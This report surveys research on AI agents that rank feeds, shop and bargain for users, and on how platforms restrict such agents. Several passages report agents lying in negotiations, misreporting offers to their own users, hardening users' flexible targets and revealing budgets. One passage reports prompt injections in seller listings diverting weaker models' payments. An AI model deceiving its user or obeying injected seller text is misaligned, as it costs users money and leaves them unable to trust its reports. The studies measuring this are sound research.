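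A developer could breach these duties without harming anyone. That would help users in court, because they could rarely prove that a slightly worse recommendation caused a loss. But users would still have to detect the breach. Lange notes that they can't see the training data or the developer's evaluations, so they can't check that the system serves them. A court could order a company to hand over such records, but somebody would first need grounds to sue. A company's managers also have duties to its shareholders, who may profit from what a duty to users would forbid.

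Subscription funding removes one motive for disloyalty. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* promises that Claude will stay free of ads so that it can act "unambiguously in our users' interests". Outsiders can easily check for visible ads, but they can't see undisclosed payments or know whether the policy will last. Subscriptions also do nothing about the unpaid biases described above, and they exclude people who can't pay. OpenAI says advertising helps keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion weekly users, which is a real benefit even if it creates a conflict of interest.

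Independent tests can measure behavior directly, without relying on anyone's promises. The basic quantity is:

steering effect = share of answers recommending a product when its maker pays − share recommending the same product when its maker doesn't pay

An outside auditor can't switch payments on and off inside ChatGPT, but could compare accounts with and without ads, or answers from before and after a company starts to advertise. By the usual statistical standards, the auditor would need only about 40 requests in each condition to detect a rise from 50% to 80%, but about 1,600 to detect a rise from 50% to 55%. Across millions of purchases, that smaller effect could be worth a great deal to a seller. The auditor would also have to test the questions an assistant asks, and repeat the tests after every update.

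Companies' own checks don't fill this gap. *TourMart* (2026), which proposes an audit for travel agents, points out that a disclosure banner doesn't change the recommendation beneath it and that outsiders can't inspect internal rules. Commercial experiments measure whether the traveler booked, so they count a booking at a worse hotel with a higher commission as a success. Academic tests may not reflect ordinary use. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) observes that most use queries written by researchers and send them through APIs, whereas users type their own into a consumer app that may behave differently.

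### Running the agent on an independent model

Users can also avoid the supplier by running an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. If they run it on their own computers, they can check that private data stays there and keep a version they trust instead of accepting each update. But they can't tell what preferences the model absorbed in training. They may also have nobody to hold responsible. Lange leaves open whether anyone owes a fiduciary duty for a model that users run themselves.

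Model quality may no longer be the main obstacle. Lazar and colleagues noted in 2025 that companies had released several models for commercial reuse that were nearly as good as the best, and routinely shrank large models into far smaller ones that did a particular task about as well. Few people would notice a small gap in quality when an agent sorts their feed, but it could matter when the agent deals with a seller that has a stronger model.

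Independence also depends on cost. Language models were still less efficient in 2025 than the ranking systems that platforms had refined over two decades, but Lazar and colleagues expected falling running costs to close most of the gap. An agent that judged 1,000 posts a day would cost its user $300 a day at 30 cents a post, but only 40 cents a day, or $12 a month, at 0.04 cents a post. Planning a purchase may take dozens of steps, so it would cost more than judging a post.

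The best open models are cheap to use, but they don't yet fit on a phone. Lazar and colleagues thought in 2025 that the strongest models of that time might run on consumer devices within about two years. Until then, most people who want a top open model will have to rent computing power, and they can't easily check what the host does with their data. They still depend less on a single provider than users of a closed assistant do, because several hosts can offer the same model and users can switch between them.

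The supply of new open models depends on companies that may have reasons to stop releasing them. In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues counted Meta and Google among the leading suppliers and expected their licenses to prohibit agents that draw revenue away from their platforms. Companies cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded, so users could keep an agent they trusted, but it would fall further behind as closed models improved.

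## Agents that shop and bargain for the user

When an agent buys something for its user, the seller may have an agent too. The price then depends partly on which agent bargains better, and the choice of product depends partly on how easily sellers can influence the buyer's agent. Researchers have tested both effects in simulated markets and, in one case, with real goods.

### Haggling between two agents

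In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over cars, electronics and homes. Both agents received information on the product's features and retail price. The buyer's agent also received a budget and an instruction to pay as little as possible. The seller's agent also received the wholesale cost and an instruction to get the highest price it could without going below that cost. They exchanged messages until the buyer accepted or walked away, or until 30 rounds had passed. Every model played both roles against every other model and against itself. The tests used 50 products, each with five budgets ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost.

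The main measure was the discount:

price reduction rate = (retail price − final price) ÷ retail price

One product in the dataset is a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale cost of $21,596. If the agents settle on $25,000, the price reduction rate is 1,995 ÷ 26,995, or 7.4%, and the seller makes $3,404. The seller could have cut the price by $5,399 before losing money, so the buyer got 37% of the possible discount.

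The seller's model affected the discount far more than the buyer's did. When the seller used GPT-3.5, the weakest model, the best and worst buyers' average discounts differed by 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, changing the seller's model moved the discount by up to 14.9 points. On the Camry, those differences would be about $700 and $4,000.

The pattern was similar with a strong model on the other side. When DeepSeek-R1 played both roles, the buyer got 6.1% off. Replacing the buyer with GPT-3.5 cut the discount to 3.0%, while replacing the seller with GPT-3.5 raised it to 17.4%. One likely reason the seller's model mattered more is that only the seller had the wholesale cost, so the buyer couldn't tell a real limit from a bluff. For a shopper, this suggests that finding a seller who concedes easily saves more than bargaining well with one who doesn't.

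Some agents also failed at the simpler task of staying within budget. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, accepted a price above its budget in 11.8% of negotiations, and GPT-3.5 did so in 6.3%. The other seven models stayed below 5%. No model exceeded a budget that covered the retail price, so these failures affected the users with the least to spend.

When given large budgets, some buyers paid more than the retail price. Often, the seller had asked about the budget and the buyer had revealed it, despite an instruction not to do so unless necessary. The seller then raised its offer toward that figure. A user therefore gains nothing by letting an agent spend $32,000 on the Camry instead of $26,995, and risks the agent revealing the higher limit.

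Agents with the largest budgets also got average discounts nearly nine percentage points lower than those with the smallest, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to agents settling as soon as a price fits the budget. Part of the difference is arithmetic, since an agent that can spend only 80% of the retail price has to get 20% off or walk away. Weak buyers with small budgets often did neither and kept asking for a lower price until the 30 rounds ran out, even after the seller had named its final price.

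### Newer models

Those nine models are now old. Tests from 2026 suggest that newer models rarely break their limits but still get quite different prices.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, ran 13 models through 1,800 negotiations each, half as buyers and half as sellers. The opponent was a fixed program with a secret limit, so any difference in results came from the model. They scored each model on its share of the bargaining range, which runs from the lowest price the seller would take to the highest the buyer would pay. For a buyer:

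share = (buyer's limit − final price) ÷ (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

A failed negotiation counts as a share of zero. Except for GPT-4o-mini, which was included as a weaker reference, the models closed well over 90% of the possible deals and broke a rule or limit in at most 2.1% of negotiations. Their average shares ran from 0.52 for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro to 0.69 for Claude Opus 4.6. If the Camry's range is the $5,399 between wholesale and retail, the difference between those two shares is worth about $930. GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.19, compared with 0.39 for a simple rule that gave up 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit with each offer.

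Oddly, all 13 models did slightly worse when the opponent's messages contained honest clues about its attitude. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models conceded too much in response to friendly messages and handled pressure badly. A seller's agent could exploit this by changing its tone without lowering its price.

*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models run a simulated business for a year and bargain with suppliers. The models kept between 0.60 and 0.81 of the bargaining range, but accepting a supplier's first quote would have scored 0.50. The choice of model made about four times as much difference as the supplier's bargaining style. Experience didn't seem to help; 16 of the 18 models tended to pay more when they bought the same item again from the same honest supplier.

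The results in Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* were much worse. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash almost always bought the product, but they paid roughly the most their users were willing to pay, so their average share of the bargaining range was close to zero. In about 90% of the negotiations, these models followed a sensible process and still got a poor price. Adding an instruction to push for the best outcome helped GPT-5.4 the most, raising its share by 0.12.

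These scores can't all describe one general level of skill. In Microsoft's test, the seller was a language model that always opened above the buyer's limit, so a buyer could negotiate the price down considerably and still end just inside that limit. The opponent in *TERMS-Bench* followed a fixed formula that made it concede over time. Each test is therefore better evidence of differences between models than of how well an agent would do against a real shop.

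Stronger models seem to negotiate better partly because they take longer to settle. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated supply chains and found that the weakest of three tiers of models settled after 2.75 rounds on average and the strongest after 3.25. The stronger models also reached more valuable deals. But when delay had a cost, the slowest of the strong models, Qwen3-Max, did worse than every model in the weakest tier. A user who needs a plumber today may be better off with an agent that settles quickly.

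Users who face a stronger agent may not do better by bargaining for themselves. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had business-school students negotiate with GPT-5 over a property price and a job offer at the end of a negotiation course. The agent did as well as the students or better. The researchers also put the rate of lying at about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in the single or low double digits for xAI's models. An agent may therefore get its user a good price but tell lies the user would not have told.

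### Unequal agents and real goods

The best evidence on unequal agents comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), because people actually exchanged the goods their agents traded. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each got $100 to spend. Their agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack without consulting them. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

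Anthropic ran three other versions of the market at the same time. In two of the four, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then its best. On average, an Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent did and bought it for $2.45 less. These gaps were roughly 12 to 13% of the average price, which was about $20. Some gaps were much larger. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

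The advantage was about the same for buyers and sellers, unlike in the Camry experiment. This fits the idea that the seller's model mattered so much there because the seller knew the wholesale cost. When colleagues sold each other their belongings, neither side had similar inside information.

People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, people rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily arise by chance. This weakens the case that competition will weed out bad agents, because users who can't tell that they overpaid have no reason to switch.

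Instructions made little difference either. Some participants asked for a tough negotiator and others for a friendly one, but toughness had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic adjusted for the tough group's higher asking prices. With 69 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect, but the result agrees with Microsoft's finding that telling an agent to try harder helps only a little.

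### When the user takes part

Anthropic's participants couldn't intervene once the market opened. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested what changes when users can. The researchers ran 11,200 negotiations with eight recent models across seven games, such as selling a used car or dividing camping supplies. In half of the runs, the agent received the user's wishes as written instructions and bargained alone. In the rest, it had to ask the user about those wishes along the way and get the user's approval for the deal. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user.

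With a user present, agents got payouts 13.7% higher on average, though only 1.4% higher in the used-car game. They negotiated longer, making 5.0 offers instead of 2.9, and made smaller concessions in six of the seven games. When the user talked with the agent at the start and then left everything to it, the gain was about half as large.

The agents also presented a flexible wish as a fixed demand more often in runs with a user (17.35%) than in runs without one (2.92%). In one case the user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side it was non-negotiable. This hardly improved payouts, and with a less patient seller it could lose a deal the user would have accepted.

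The agent also misled its own user in 14.3% of runs, usually by misreporting the negotiation. One agent pushed its user to accept by claiming that the seller wouldn't lower the price, though the seller had never said so. Claude Haiku 4.5 misled its user in 50% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.6%. When the user answered every question with a passive message such as "I'll leave it to you", the financial gain disappeared, but agents still misled the user in 8.6% of runs.

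So requiring the user's approval is a weak safeguard if the user sees only the agent's account of the offers. In the experiment, users couldn't read the messages between the two agents. An app could avoid much of this problem by copying the seller's offer directly from the negotiation record and showing it next to the agent's summary. Real users may be more suspicious or less attentive than the simulated one.

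### How listings influence a buying agent

Most shopping involves choosing between products at fixed prices, so a shop can gain more by influencing the agent's choice than by out-bargaining it. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to measure what influences that choice. Each page showed eight real Amazon products in two rows of four. For each of eight categories, such as staplers and toothpaste, the researchers generated 500 pages, randomizing the products' positions and tags and varying their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. Three models then picked a product for a typical person.

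The researchers fitted a standard model of choice to the results. Each product gets a utility, U, which adds up the effects of its position, tags, price, rating and reviews, plus a term for the product itself. The chance that the agent picks product j is:

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) ÷ [exp(U₁) + exp(U₂) + … + exp(U₈)]

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, an "Overall Pick" tag from the shop adds 1.897 to a product's utility. This multiplies the odds that the agent chooses the product by exp(1.897), or about 6.7, which raises a 10% chance to 42.6%. The table shows the effect of this and other changes from the same 10% baseline. The price and position rows are calculated in the same way from the published estimates.

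| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Moved from the bottom row to the top | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

With all three models, the shop's endorsement or a place in the top row raised a product's chance of being chosen more than a 10% price cut did. The shop controls both endorsements and placement, so an agent that relies on them reproduces much of the ranking it was supposed to check. The models were less likely to choose products tagged "Sponsored", but an ad could still help a product by moving it up the page. With Claude Sonnet 4, moving from the bottom row to the top would raise a product's chance from 10% to about 25%, even with the tag.

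Telling the models to ignore position hardly helped, and the bias also appeared when they received a plain list instead of a web page. Also telling them to prioritize price made them rely less on the shop's endorsement. A more dependable fix would be to shuffle the products and remove the tags before the model sees them, much as a browser extension reorders a feed. The model would still favor certain positions, but the shop could no longer decide which products filled them. However, removing the tags would also deprive the agent of useful endorsements.

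Sellers can also write product descriptions to appeal to the buying agent. Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite one product's description this way, without inventing features. The rewrite raised the product's share of purchases by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. In three-quarters of the cases the change wasn't statistically significant, but one phone cover gained 23.6 points. These gains might shrink if every seller did the same, and buyers would then face a page of descriptions written for their agents.

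### Fast sellers and dishonest ones

If finding a generous seller matters more than bargaining skill, a good agent should compare several offers, but the agents in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) mostly didn't. In this simulated market from Microsoft, customers' agents searched for restaurants or contractors, asked about prices and services, and paid for one of the proposals they received. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Several models came close to the best possible result when the researchers gave them the three best matches, but they did worse when they had to search for themselves.

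The agents chose the first proposal they received 60–100% of the time and the third almost never, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 cut customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, the least affected model, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led agents to contact unsuitable businesses and accept their early offers.

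The preference for speed looks fairly easy to fix without changing the model. The software could collect offers for a minute and then show them to the model together, in random order. Until developers do this, a business that wants customers' agents to choose it has more reason to buy faster servers than to cut prices.

Bansal and colleagues also tested agents against dishonest businesses that claimed false awards or popularity, spread scares about competitors, or put prompt injections in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, although strong injected instructions had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models did badly, and injected instructions often diverted all of their payments to the dishonest business.

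These tricks were crude, and the newer models handled them best. Microsoft's later *SocialReasoning-Bench* also tested buyers against manipulative sellers. The buyers sometimes refused to deal, and when they negotiated, they got prices about as poor as those they got from honest sellers. But dishonest sellers will adapt, and they can test a page privately against the popular models before publishing it. A small model on the user's device may be the easiest to fool.

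### Who would have the better agent

If better agents get better prices, people who can pay for better agents will have an advantage. The size of that advantage depends on how much better the expensive agents bargain, and the evidence is mixed. In *Project Deal*, a company's best model clearly beat its smallest. In *TERMS-Bench*, Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open-weight model, got 64% of the bargaining range and GPT-5.5 got 61%. In *PieArena*, extra software that tracked the other side's preferences and planned each round helped weak models a lot and the strongest very little. Developers of cheap agents could therefore close some of the gap without a better model.

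Even if everyone could buy the same agents, those who spend more would have more reason to pay for a good one. A better agent pays for itself if:

saving rate × yearly spending on negotiable purchases > extra yearly cost of the agent

In Zhu, Sun and colleagues' experiment, two of the three weaker buyer agents paid about 2% more than a strong one. If a better agent saved 2% and cost an extra $20 a month, it would pay off only for someone who spent more than $12,000 a year on things with a negotiable price. Someone who spent $50,000 would gain $760 a year after the extra fee, while someone who spent $5,000 would lose $140.

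The gap between businesses and consumers will probably be larger than the gap between rich and poor consumers. If its agent gets $100 more per car, a dealer that sells 1,000 cars a year earns another $100,000, enough to justify building a specialized agent. A buyer with an equally good agent saves $100 once every few years. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes a simulator in which models generate large amounts of training data by bargaining with each other. A large seller could add records of its own negotiations, which no single customer has.

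Fixed prices currently protect people from much of this, because a bad negotiator pays the same for toothpaste as a good one. But haggling is rare in shops partly because it takes up staff and customers' time, and with agents it would take up almost none. If shops responded by negotiating every price, people with weak agents would lose that protection.

### Bargaining for many users at once

An agent provider might counter the seller's advantage by bargaining for all its users together. In the experiments, each agent bargained for one person, so the case for joint bargaining rests mostly on theory.

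Suppose a dealer makes a profit of m on each car, and N of a provider's users are about to buy there. The provider asks for a discount of d for each of them. If the dealer refuses, the provider can persuade a share s of these users to buy elsewhere. The dealer earns N × (m − d) by agreeing and N × (1 − s) × m by refusing, so it does better to agree if:

d < s × m

If the dealer makes a profit of $3,000 a car and the provider can move 30% of its users, the dealer should accept any discount below $900, regardless of how many users the provider has. A single shopper could get the same discount if the dealer thought there was a 30% chance of losing the sale. In this model, the pool has an advantage because the dealer may find its threat easier to believe after seeing where the provider sent its users in past months.

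Allouah and colleagues' results suggest that a provider could shift a lot of demand. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit in 45% of trials, while the other two models chose it in about 25%. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash substantially changed which products it bought, although the products hadn't changed. But the agents chose for users with no stated preferences, whose purchases would be the easiest to influence. A provider would have much less leverage over a shop that sold something the provider's users specifically wanted.

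Size helps a provider more directly by giving it information about prices. A provider that handled thousands of car purchases would know the lowest price each dealer had recently accepted. This would offset part of the dealer's advantage from knowing the wholesale cost, even if no user was willing to switch dealers. But users would have to share what they paid, and dealers might insist on confidentiality or refuse to deal with the agent.

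The same concentration creates risks. The provider might use its leverage to collect payments from sellers instead of discounts for users. Small sellers could lose access to many customers at once if the provider's model happened not to pick them, just as none of the three models ever chose two stapler brands. A manipulative page that worked on one user's agent would probably work on all of them. Users' interests also sometimes conflict. If two users want the same apartment, a shared provider can't get the best result for both, and it knows the most each will pay.

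## How platforms respond to outside rankers and agents

A platform that dislikes an outside ranker or agent can respond in ways that range from copying it to banning the people who use it. How severely the platform responds seems to depend mostly on how much money the tool costs it.

### Copying the tool

The mildest response is to offer users some of the control that outside tools provide. Instagram added a chronological feed of followed accounts in 2022, though users couldn't make it the default. In December 2025 it began showing American users the topics its algorithm had picked for their short-video feed and letting them change the list. The industry calls copying an outsider's product "sherlocking", and Hogg and colleagues count Instagram's Reels and Twitter's Spaces as examples. The outside developer then has to compete with a free version that is already in the app and works on phones.

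Users gain if a platform's copy of an outside tool works well, but the platform decides how much each control does, and users have no easy way to find out. When Mozilla tested YouTube's feedback buttons in 2022, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, while "Not interested" prevented only 11%.

### Closing the API or raising its price

In January 2023 Twitter cut off Tweetbot, Twitterrific and other outside apps for reading tweets, then changed its developer rules to forbid substitutes for its own app. That spring it ended most free use of its API. A $100-a-month plan let a developer read 10,000 posts a month, and large-scale access reportedly started at $42,000 a month. A ranker that scored 1,000 posts a day for one person would have reached the $100 plan's monthly limit in ten days.

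In July 2023, Reddit began charging outside apps $0.24 per 1,000 API requests. Christian Selig, who developed the popular Reddit-reading app Apollo, said its average user made 344 requests a day, which would cost about $2.50 a month. He estimated that Apollo would owe about $20 million a year in total, and he closed the app. Thousands of Reddit communities went private in protest. Reddit kept the price but exempted some moderation tools and noncommercial apps for disabled users.

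Twitter and Reddit had a reasonable complaint about third-party apps, which used their servers without showing their ads. Reddit also didn't want to give AI companies its data for free. But a fee would have made up for the lost advertising revenue, and Twitter's rule banned competing apps even if they were willing to pay.

### Ad blockers and the fight over page code

Ad blockers have filtered websites without the owners' consent for more than twenty years, so they are the best guide to what happens when a platform can't stop an outside tool by closing an API.

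Adblock Plus, launched in 2006, used lists kept by volunteers to block or hide ads. Readers got faster, cleaner pages, and publishers lost the income from those visits. In 2011 its makers began letting "acceptable ads" through by default, though users could switch this off. They charged the largest advertisers and publishers, typically 30% of the ad income that the exception restored. Google, Microsoft and Amazon were among those that paid. The tool now earned its money from advertisers, although people had installed it to avoid ads, and a personal agent's supplier might come to do the same.

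In August 2016, Facebook changed the code of its desktop site so that ads looked like ordinary posts to ad blockers. Volunteers found a workaround within two days, and Facebook changed the code again. Its desktop ad revenue still rose 18% year over year in the third quarter, and the company attributed much of the increase to its work against ad blocking. A re-ranker is more vulnerable to this tactic than an ad blocker because it has to identify the text and author of every post, and any change to the page's format can break it.

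YouTube went further in 2023 and stopped playing videos for many people with ad blockers unless they allowed ads or paid for a subscription.

Browser makers can also limit what these tools do. Google, which sells ads, makes Chrome, the most widely used browser. Under Chrome's old extension system, Manifest V2, an ad blocker could run its own code on each request a page made and decide whether to stop it. Under Manifest V3, the blocker mostly gives Chrome a list of rules in advance, limited in number and type, and Chrome applies them. Google said it made the change for security, privacy and speed, and an extension that inspects every request can spy on its user. But the change also weakened tools that reduce Google's income. Chrome phased out the old extensions in 2024 and 2025, including the full version of the blocker uBlock Origin, while Firefox kept supporting it. A reduced version for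 Chrome still blocks most ads.

Manifest V3 affected re-rankers less, because those in the experiments on X and Facebook change the feed inside the page, which Chrome still allows. However, it also bars extensions from downloading new code, so when a platform changes its page, a developer may have to submit the fix to Google's extension store and wait for approval.

### Rules for agents, and blocks

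Online shops have moved quickly against AI agents. Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) require an agent to identify itself by name in every request and to answer truthfully if asked whether it is a computer. The agent may not imitate human typing or solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to tell people from software, and it must leave when told to. Amazon may also limit any agent "at our sole discretion". An agent that follows these rules is therefore easy to block and has no guarantee of continued access.

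Amazon began by asking AI crawlers to keep out. Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025) reported that it had added six of them to its robots.txt, a public file of such requests, which bots can ignore. Amazon later shut out Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, after warning that it was shopping without identifying itself. According to dig.watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*, Perplexity argued that an agent inherits its user's permissions, while Amazon compared agents to delivery and travel services, which identify themselves to the businesses they deal with.

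The dispute grew in September 2026, when Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can shop. Amazon asked Meta to keep Muse out of its store and blocked the agent after Meta declined. Muse's attempts to shop there now trigger a notice that it isn't authorized, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

eBay's user agreement bans "buy-for-me agents" that place orders without human review, but its blocks have also affected an agent that only searched. One user had Muse compile a daily digest of watches for sale, with prices, shipping costs and notes on condition, until eBay cut it off. Apetrei (2026), in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse*, reports that Muse sometimes sent people to outside sites that mirrored eBay's listings instead. A block can therefore leave users with a worse source, since a copied listing may be out of date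 or fraudulent. eBay says it has no blanket ban and does permit some agent-assisted browsing.

Other companies are still deciding how to treat agents. Target lets them browse in some cases and blocks them in others. The clothing marketplace Depop will restrict agents in the United States from January 2027, according to Morton's *Depop Adds AI Agent Restrictions, Arbitration & Class Action Waiver* (2026). Gazetteer SF's *The internet is starting to look like 'complete anarchy'* (2026) describes online businesses improvising policies while some users find workarounds.

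### Banning accounts

In 2021 Facebook permanently disabled the account of Louis Barclay, who developed the browser extension Unfollow Everything. The extension emptied a user's news feed by unfollowing every friend, group and page, but the user could still visit each one individually. Facebook also threatened legal action, and Barclay withdrew the tool.

A ban harms a user far more than a blocked tool does, because the user can lose contacts, photos, purchases or a business. Amazon's terms also let it close accounts, and they make the account holder responsible for everything done under the account. If Amazon closed an account because of an agent, the customer would lose all access to the store, while the agent's supplier would lose only that customer's shopping there. A few well-publicized bans would probably deter many people from using such tools, so a platform doesn't need to catch everyone.

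### Giving the filter less to work with

A platform can also leave a filter running and supply it with worse material. If a filter sees n items, and a share p of them meets the user's standard, then on average:

good items available = n × p

To find ten good items, the filter has to look through about 10 ÷ p. The table shows how quickly that becomes difficult.

| Share that meets the standard | Good items in a batch of 30 | Items needed to find ten good ones |
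|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 20 |
| 20% | 6 | 50 |
| 10% | 3 | 100 |
| 2% | 0.6 | 500 |

If the user wants 50% of the items the platform supplies, the filter can put those at the top of the feed and hide the rest. When that share is only 2%, more than half of all batches of 30 contain nothing the user wants, however well the filter ranks them.

The filter can fetch more posts, but the platform can limit that too. In July 2023, Twitter limited non-paying accounts to reading 600 posts a day, soon raised to 1,000, and blamed data scraping. If 2% of the posts fetched are good, even a perfect filter could find only 12 good ones a day under the 600-post limit.

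The share of a feed that passes a user's filter can fall for reasons unrelated to filters. Meta, which was competing with TikTok, said in mid-2022 that about 15% of the posts in a Facebook feed were recommendations from accounts the user didn't follow, and in early 2024 that the figure was about 30%. At those rates, a filter that keeps only followed accounts would go from keeping about 25 posts in a batch of 30 to keeping 21. No documented case shows a social platform deliberately worsening a feed to defeat a re-ranker. The closest is YouTube's 2024 test of inserting ads directly into the video stream, which left ad blockers no separate ad to stop. Outsiders would struggle to spot a case on a social platform because they would have to compare what it delivered to similar accounts with and without the filter.

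Would it pay? Worsening everyone's feed would annoy people who don't use filters, so the platform would first have to identify those who do. Amazon's naming rule would make that simple for agents, although there is no evidence that Amazon shows them different products. Suppose the platform earns R a day from a user without the filter and r from a user with it. After it worsens the feed, a share u of filter users uninstall the filter, a share k keep it and bring in a smaller amount r′, and the rest leave the platform. The platform gains if:

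u × R + k × r′ > r

Say R is 20 cents, r is 16 and r′ is 8. If 80% uninstall the filter and 15% keep it, the platform earns an average of 17.2 cents per original filter user, more than the 16 cents it would earn by leaving the filter alone. If only 50% uninstall it and 40% keep it, the average falls to 13.2 cents, and the platform would have earned more by leaving the filter alone.

When R and r are nearly equal, a platform gains little by fighting an outside tool. The extension in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge left ads in place and changed daily use by seconds, so a platform would have had little financial reason to fight it. An ad blocker brings r close to zero, which helps explain why platforms have fought ad blockers so hard.

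The platform's adaptation could even help the user. Someone whose filter hides taunts can't reply to them, so an algorithm that predicts replies from past behavior should gradually deliver fewer taunts. The share p would then rise without anyone at the platform intending it.

### Users who click to train the algorithm

People already adjust their behavior because they know the algorithm learns from it. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) reports a survey of TikTok users in which nearly 60% did this to influence their feeds. One user watched videos in the "right" categories to the end even when they were dull, and skipped anything in the wrong ones.

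Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people change their behavior depending on how they think a recommendation algorithm works. They had 750 people use a music player they had built, telling some that its algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes and others that it relied mainly on listening time. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second. In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they changed their behavior on real platforms to influence their recommendations. Some kept separate accounts for different moods.

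When users change what they click on to steer their recommendations, the platform can benefit at first. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) gives the example of a film service that recognizes only three kinds of viewer: horror fans, comedy fans and people who watch both. Suppose a viewer enjoys 80% of horror films and 10% of comedies. If the viewer clicks on everything that looks enjoyable, the service infers an equal interest in both and recommends half of each, so the viewer enjoys 45 films out of 100. If the viewer ignores even the good comedies, the service recommends only horror, so the viewer enjoys 80 and the service gets more clicks.

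When a service wants to change its algorithm, data collected under the old one can mislead it about how people would behave under the new one. If its records show that a viewer never clicks on comedies, the service might predict that showing less horror would drive this person away. But the viewer might start clicking on comedies once doing so no longer made the recommendations worse.

Strategic clicking can also hurt users, even when the platform's goals match theirs exactly. In Haupt and colleagues' model, people with minority tastes avoid popular items they would enjoy so that the algorithm won't mistake them for mainstream users. Haupt and colleagues propose an automatic incognito mode, which would let people watch something without affecting their recommendations. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry suggest that platforms offer several algorithms, so that users have less need to trick the one they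 have. Middleware would also give users a choice of algorithms.

### When an agent does the clicking

In Cen, Ilyas and Mądry's model, acting unnaturally has a cost for the user:

long-run payoff = enjoyment − λ × distance from natural behavior

For a person, λ reflects the tedium of sitting through dull videos and the regret of skipping good ones. An agent doesn't get bored, so its λ could be close to zero, and it could train a feed while its user slept. More users would then find it worthwhile to shape their data, and the platform's records would become a less accurate measure of what people like.

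An agent may also click on a product for reasons unrelated to taste, such as to compare prices or because the product was in the top row. Dastidar (2026) argues in *Behind the Prompt* that better detection can't solve this problem, because a hidden instruction from the user could explain any action an agent takes. In data from 47,000 agents on a social network built for them, a click-prediction model's score on a standard accuracy measure fell by 8.5% as lower-quality agents entered the training data.

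*Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (Li, Han and Zhang, 2026) tested ways to predict which forums AI agents would join next on Moltbook, a site like Reddit where only AI agents can post. Recommending popular forums, or forums that shared members with those an agent already used, worked better than trying to learn the agent's individual tastes. The agents' descriptions of themselves didn't help. If agents on ordinary platforms behave like this, a platform might want to detect them and leave their activity out of its training data.

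These agents were socializing with one another, so the results may not apply to an agent that buys groceries for the same family every week. Its purchases could be a very good record of what the family wants. Excluding the agent's data would protect other users' recommendations from errors, but the family's own recommendations would stop improving.

Agents could also act together. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) shows mathematically that when an algorithm has learned too little about a minority's tastes, other users can improve the minority's recommendations by rating its favorite items highly, without worsening their own. It would be hard to persuade thousands of people to do this, but one agent provider could arrange it with a software update. A provider could promote a paying seller's product in the same way, and the platform might not be able to tell the two apart.

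### The platforms' case for refusing

Security is the platforms' most convincing reason for restricting outside access. Amazon objects that Meta's Muse captures customers' credentials. Meta replies that it keeps them in secure storage that the AI model cannot access. Even if that works, one company would hold the passwords to many people's accounts at many shops, making it a valuable target for attackers. Social platforms can also cite a personality quiz that used Facebook's API to gather data on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never taken the quiz. The data reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and Facebook tightened access in 2018 after the scandal broke.

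Agents can also inconvenience other customers. Muse could hold items on The RealReal, a secondhand designer site, by repeatedly adding them to a user's cart. Many items on such sites are one of a kind, so nobody else could buy them in the meantime. The RealReal updated its defenses against bots after *The Verge* reported the problem. Agents also add to the load on a site's servers. Limits on carts and page requests would address both problems without banning agents.

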